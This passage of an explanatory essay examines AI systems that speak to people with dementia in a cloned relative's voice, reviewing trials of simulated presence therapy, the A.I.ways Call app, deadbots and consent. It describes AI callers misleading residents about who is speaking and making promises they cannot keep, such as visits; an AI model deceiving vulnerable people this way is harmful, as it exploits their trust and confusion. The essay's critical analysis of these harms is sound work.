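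A few calm days are little evidence that the notices don't upset her. If one notice in four upsets her, three in a row will still pass without upsetting her 42% of the time, and ten in a row about 6% of the time. But two clear upsets in the first week are reason enough to change the wording or the time of day, or to drop the spoken notice and rely on the voice.

The record should also include a count of the mistakes that the notices are meant to prevent, such as presents, invitations, missed lunches and offers of money. If she still waits in the hall for the caller every Thursday, the schedule has failed, even if it never upsets her or even if she can recite the notices perfectly.

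## When the AI speaks in a relative's voice

A plainly artificial voice helps someone who forgets within minutes, because she can notice it in every sentence. If an AI caller instead uses a voice that software has cloned from recordings of her daughter Anna, every sentence misleads her, because she has good reason to think Anna is on the line.

When an AI speaks in the voice of a resident's relative, Anna, the resident can be wrong about who is speaking as well as whether the speaker is human, and an ordinary disclosure may not help. If she hears "This is a computer" in Anna's voice, she could easily think that Anna is ringing from her laptop. Unlike a resident who thinks an imaginary young lady is ringing, she is mistaken about a real person, and may believe that Anna knows about her sore hip and has promised to come on Sunday.

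In the Swiss interviews for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, complaints about deception mostly concerned the idea of giving the robot Pepper a loved one's voice. "If it's the son, then it's the son," one older participant objected. Several people thought a robot should keep its own funny way of speaking.

### Tapes from the family

Simulated presence means playing or generating a relative's voice or image to calm a person with dementia. The practice is older than voice cloning and grew out of the observation that nursing home residents with more family visitors were less agitated. Relatives can't always visit, and residents may soon forget a visit, so in 1995 Woods and Ashley played tapes made by carers to 27 residents. They reported less verbal aggression and more smiling and singing. In 7% of observations, behaviour stayed the same or got worse.

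*Simulated presence therapy for dementia*, a Cochrane review by Abraha, Rimland and colleagues (2020), found three controlled trials, all in nursing homes. The trials enrolled 144 people and analysed data from 116, most of whom had severe dementia. Each participant received several treatments in turn.

In a 1999 American trial, 54 residents listened through a headset to a tape of a relative's side of a telephone conversation, full of shared memories. For comparison, they also heard a tape of someone reading newspaper articles. Observers who did not know which treatment was in use found no overall effect on agitation. The nursing staff, who played the tapes, recorded that the family tape reduced agitation more often than the newspaper tape or usual care. Neither result is reliable, because the staff may have seen what they hoped to see, and the observers worked to a fixed timetable and were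 rarely there while a tape was playing.

Another American trial, from 1997, tested family videos with residents who shouted or complained several times a day. Only 32 of the 60 participants had complete data. Their disruptive talk fell by 46% during the family video, 31% during their favourite music, 56% when a research assistant kept them company, and 16% when nobody did anything. Nurses' ratings showed no significant effect of any treatment.

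In the 2007 Australian trial of 30 residents, a family tape reduced physical agitation more than a tape of someone reading from a gardening book, but not significantly more than music. The advantage was gone 15 minutes after the tape ended. Some residents became more agitated and threw the headphones away, though the researchers did not report how many.

In their Cochrane review, Abraha and colleagues rated the certainty of all this evidence as very low and drew no conclusion about whether the therapy works. An earlier analysis by Zetteler (2008) pooled four studies and found a fairly large benefit (effect size 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.02), but the Cochrane review included only one of those four. The three trials in the Cochrane review measured only behaviour. They didn't measure quality of life or the burden on carers, and they can't show whether listeners thought a relative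 was on the telephone. ARIIA's *Simulated Presence Therapy* (2022), Australian guidance for aged care, recommends caution until more is known about harms, and perhaps supervision by a trained practitioner.

Later studies of recordings add a little evidence. *Supportive Interventions Involving Family Carers of Patients With Delirium Superimposed on Dementia* describes a randomised trial of one-minute family videos for agitated hospital patients with delirium. The videos slightly reduced agitation, and 67 of the 111 patients who completed the trial had dementia. In *Does an Audio Wearable Lead to Agitation Reduction in Dementia*, Shah, Basapur and colleagues (2025) tested Memesto, a device worn round the neck that plays recorded messages and music. Agitation fell by at least 30% in six of nine people over ten weeks. But the study had no comparison group, the carers who rated agitation knew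 about the device, and two of the eight researchers work for its maker.

### Voices that can reply

Unlike a tape of a relative's voice, generative AI can respond to what the listener says. In 2022 the Broadband Commission described a plan by the Korean telecommunications company KT to put family members' synthesised voices in its care speakers for older people. *MemoryCompanion* (2023) proposed combining GPT, voice cloning and an animated face to give people with Alzheimer's disease "the sensation of communicating with familiar individuals".

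*SPASCA*, by Köksal, Gu and colleagues in Singapore, describes an on-screen avatar that can take a familiar caregiver's face. Its speech comes from a standard text-to-speech service, and its language model imitates a physiotherapist's conversational style. A resident could therefore see her daughter's face speaking in a stranger's voice and manner. According to A*STAR's *A tireless friend in dementia care* (2025), the team was still evaluating the system with people with dementia in October 2025, and accurate lip movements had mattered less to these users than the developers expected. If that holds more widely, a crude imitation may be enough to mislead someone, or people may enjoy the avatar without taking it for the caregiver.

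### A.I.ways Call

A South Korean app, A.I.ways Call, answers calls from people with early-stage dementia in a family carer's voice. The advertising agency Daehong created it with Bobath Memorial Hospital, whose director, the neurologist Haeri Na, advised on the project. The app addresses the problem of repeated calls. An anxious person who can't remember her last call may ring her son every few minutes all afternoon. Branding in Asia's *‘A.I.ways Call’ Uses AI to Keep Dementia Patients Connected via Family Voices* cites Korean research in which nearly a third of family carers had depressive symptoms related to such calls.

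The app learns the carer's voice patterns and usual topics, holds the conversation, and sends the carer a summary. Daehong has launched it as a "social impact campaign", and researchers at Ewha Womans University have run a pilot study. Branding in Asia doesn't report how many families use it.

In the pilot, expressions of anxiety and distress reportedly fell by about 70%, and carers felt less stressed. The 70% figure is weak evidence without the number of participants or a comparison group. People may have calmed down because they got a response, and a voice that didn't imitate a relative might have worked as well.

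The app's main safeguard is telling users that they are speaking with an AI service, and people with early-stage dementia are the most likely to understand this notice. But someone who rings again because she has forgotten the last call has probably forgotten the notice too, so she needs to hear it every time. The carer's summary is another safeguard, though Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea* notes that the app raises concerns over safety.

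One comment offered as evidence of the pilot's success is "I feel reassured because you're here." The speaker may have been talking warmly to a machine, as many people do. She may also have thought her son was there, in which case the disclosure had failed and the failure was counted as a benefit. Asking her afterwards who she had been talking to would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

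### Imitating the dead

Companies also imitate people who have died. Some products stay close to recordings. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes HereAfter AI, which retrieves stories that a person narrated in life, and StoryFile, which picks from the person's filmed answers. Others generate new sentences. *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives* (Grieshaber and Hadero, 2024) describes Michael Bommer, who made an AI version of himself for his wife while he was dying of colon cancer. The Debrief reports a University of Colorado Boulder study of 16 people who talked to such imitations. One participant said that a conversation with her late grandmother gave her a sense of closure she had not had before.

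That kind of comfort depends on knowing that the person is dead. Nora, the widow who searched her care home for John, was relieved when staff helped her remember his funeral, because she could stop looking. If an AI had just spoken to her on the telephone in John's voice, she would have had good reason to keep looking.

Even if Nora already believed John was alive, his voice gives her new and very persuasive evidence for it, while a carer who goes along with her only follows what she says. The voice could also bring the belief back on a day when she remembered the truth. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing* warns that deepfake therapy may lead to overattachment and blur reality, even for patients in treatment with a therapist. A home that wants to give Nora her husband's voice can play her an old family film and watch it with her.

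*Non-death loss and GenAI* considers the reverse case, in which the AI imitates the person with dementia as she used to be, for relatives who are grieving while she is still alive. The relatives would know that they were talking to an AI, so the difficulty is whether she agreed to be imitated while she was still able to consent.

### The case for answering as Anna

Defenders of the cloned voice can fairly ask what would happen without it. Anna may not answer the phone, or she may answer for the fifteenth time and snap. One carer in the Swiss study recalled a call about her mother, who had dementia and was raging in the background. The carer couldn't leave work and no other relative was available, so she would have been glad to send a Pepper robot with her own voice. A few minutes of pretence might well have been kinder than sedation or restraint, if those were the realistic alternatives.

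But this argument is for emergencies, and A.I.ways Call is for everyday use. An AI doesn't need a relative's voice to be patient with repetition either. Smith, in *Could dementia patients benefit from an AI companion*, describes Frank Poulsen, a 72-year-old with mild cognitive impairment who can tell an AI called Sunny the same story again and again. "Sunny has no judgment," his wife said. No published trial seems to have compared the same AI in a relative's voice and in a voice of its own, so it is unknown whether the relative's voice adds enough benefit to justify the extra deception.

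### The case against

The calls may replace some real contact with relatives. In the 1997 trial, a research assistant's company reduced disruptive talk at least as much as a video of a relative did. Anna might use the time she saves to visit in a better mood, or she might read a cheerful summary and decide that her mother has had enough company this week. A home can find out which by counting Anna's visits and calls before and after the AI calls begin.

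Invented promises also do more damage in a relative's voice. ICT&health notes that AI care calls can make promises they cannot keep, but the Korean service that offered a resident rice was not posing as a relative. If software says "I'll be there on Sunday" as Anna, her mother will blame Anna when nobody comes. Anna may not know about the promise unless the summary includes it. Her mother may also complain to "Anna" about Anna's brother, and the summary could go to him.

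Criminals also clone relatives' voices. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites a marketing professor who says a familiar voice lowers people's defences and advises every family to agree on a safe word. That is good advice for people who can remember the word and think to ask for it in a panic, but someone with moderate dementia probably can't. Daily calls from a slightly odd-sounding Anna might also get the listener used to the oddness that should make her suspicious, though nobody seems to have tested this. Fraudsters don't need a care app to copy a voice, so the added risk may be small, but the family should use protections that don't rely on memory, such as asking the bank to limit payments.

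Finally, the voice makes it harder for a resident to refuse. She can hang up on a computer that bores her, but she is much less likely to hang up on her daughter's voice, so staff can't treat a long call as a sign that she wanted it.

### Whether a recording is more honest than a generated reply

Suppose Anna records "I love you, Mum, and I'm thinking of you." The words are hers and she means them, as in a letter. If software generates the same sentence in Anna's voice at three in the morning, it sounds like the same message, but Anna is asleep and nobody is thinking of her mother.

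A recording of a relative can still deceive. In the 1999 trial, relatives recorded one side of a telephone call, so a listener could easily believe the call was live. Systems that select from recorded answers can also mislead, because the relative may really have said "Yes, of course, darling", but not in answer to "Are you coming on Sunday?"

A generated voice could be more honest than a tape recording in one respect. If Anna's mother asks, "Is that you, Anna?", a tape keeps playing, but software can reply, "No, I'm a computer that sounds like Anna. Shall I ring her?" The company must be willing to break the illusion whenever somebody doubts it, and even then this doesn't help a person who never doubts the voice and so never asks.

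The moral difference therefore depends less on the technology than on who chose the words and what the listener thinks is happening. A recording has a large practical advantage because Anna and the staff can hear all of it beforehand. If a carer says, "Anna made this for you on Tuesday, shall we listen?", her mother can hear Anna's voice without anyone having to pretend.

### What Anna's permission covers

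Anna can agree to have her own voice copied. Without her agreement, the service would wrong her as well as her mother. But her permission doesn't make her mother any less deceived, and even a proxy with legal authority should not agree to deception in general.

Anna may well know what her mother would have accepted, but the calls also relieve Anna, so someone else should check her judgement. She also can't review the sentences in advance, because the system composes them during the call. Her mother may trust what the system says because she trusts Anna, even though Anna can't predict what it will say.

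The law doesn't settle the matter. China dropped its proposed ban on simulating older users' relatives. The EU's exemption for personal use can cover a daughter who sets up the voice at home, but not the company that supplies it.

### What a care home should ask first

1. Would something more open work? The home should first try a recording that staff introduce as a recording, favourite music, or an AI with its own name and voice.
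2. What did the resident say about this when she could follow the explanation? "Play me Anna's messages" is not agreement to an imitation of Anna.
3. Why is she calling? Pain, hunger or a frightening neighbour needs a person to deal with it, and a soothing voice could delay that.
4. What happens when she asks for the real Anna? Someone should know who will try to reach her, how soon, and what the resident will hear if Anna can't come to the telephone.
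5. What is the voice forbidden to say? It should not promise visits, give family news, discuss money or advise on medicines, and staff should test these limits themselves.
6. Who reads the summaries, and can they check them against the full conversation?
7. Who holds the voice model, and who can have it deleted? The answer should cover Anna changing her mind, and Anna dying before her mother.
8. What would make the home stop? Fewer real visits, waiting at the door for Anna, or distress after calls should each be enough, and somebody other than Anna or the company should have the power to decide.

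A home can reasonably let a resident in the early stages hear the imitated voice if she likes it and knows it is an imitation, as long as staff keep checking that she still knows. Once she regularly mistakes it for Anna, the home should stop the generated calls and go back to recordings that Anna made.
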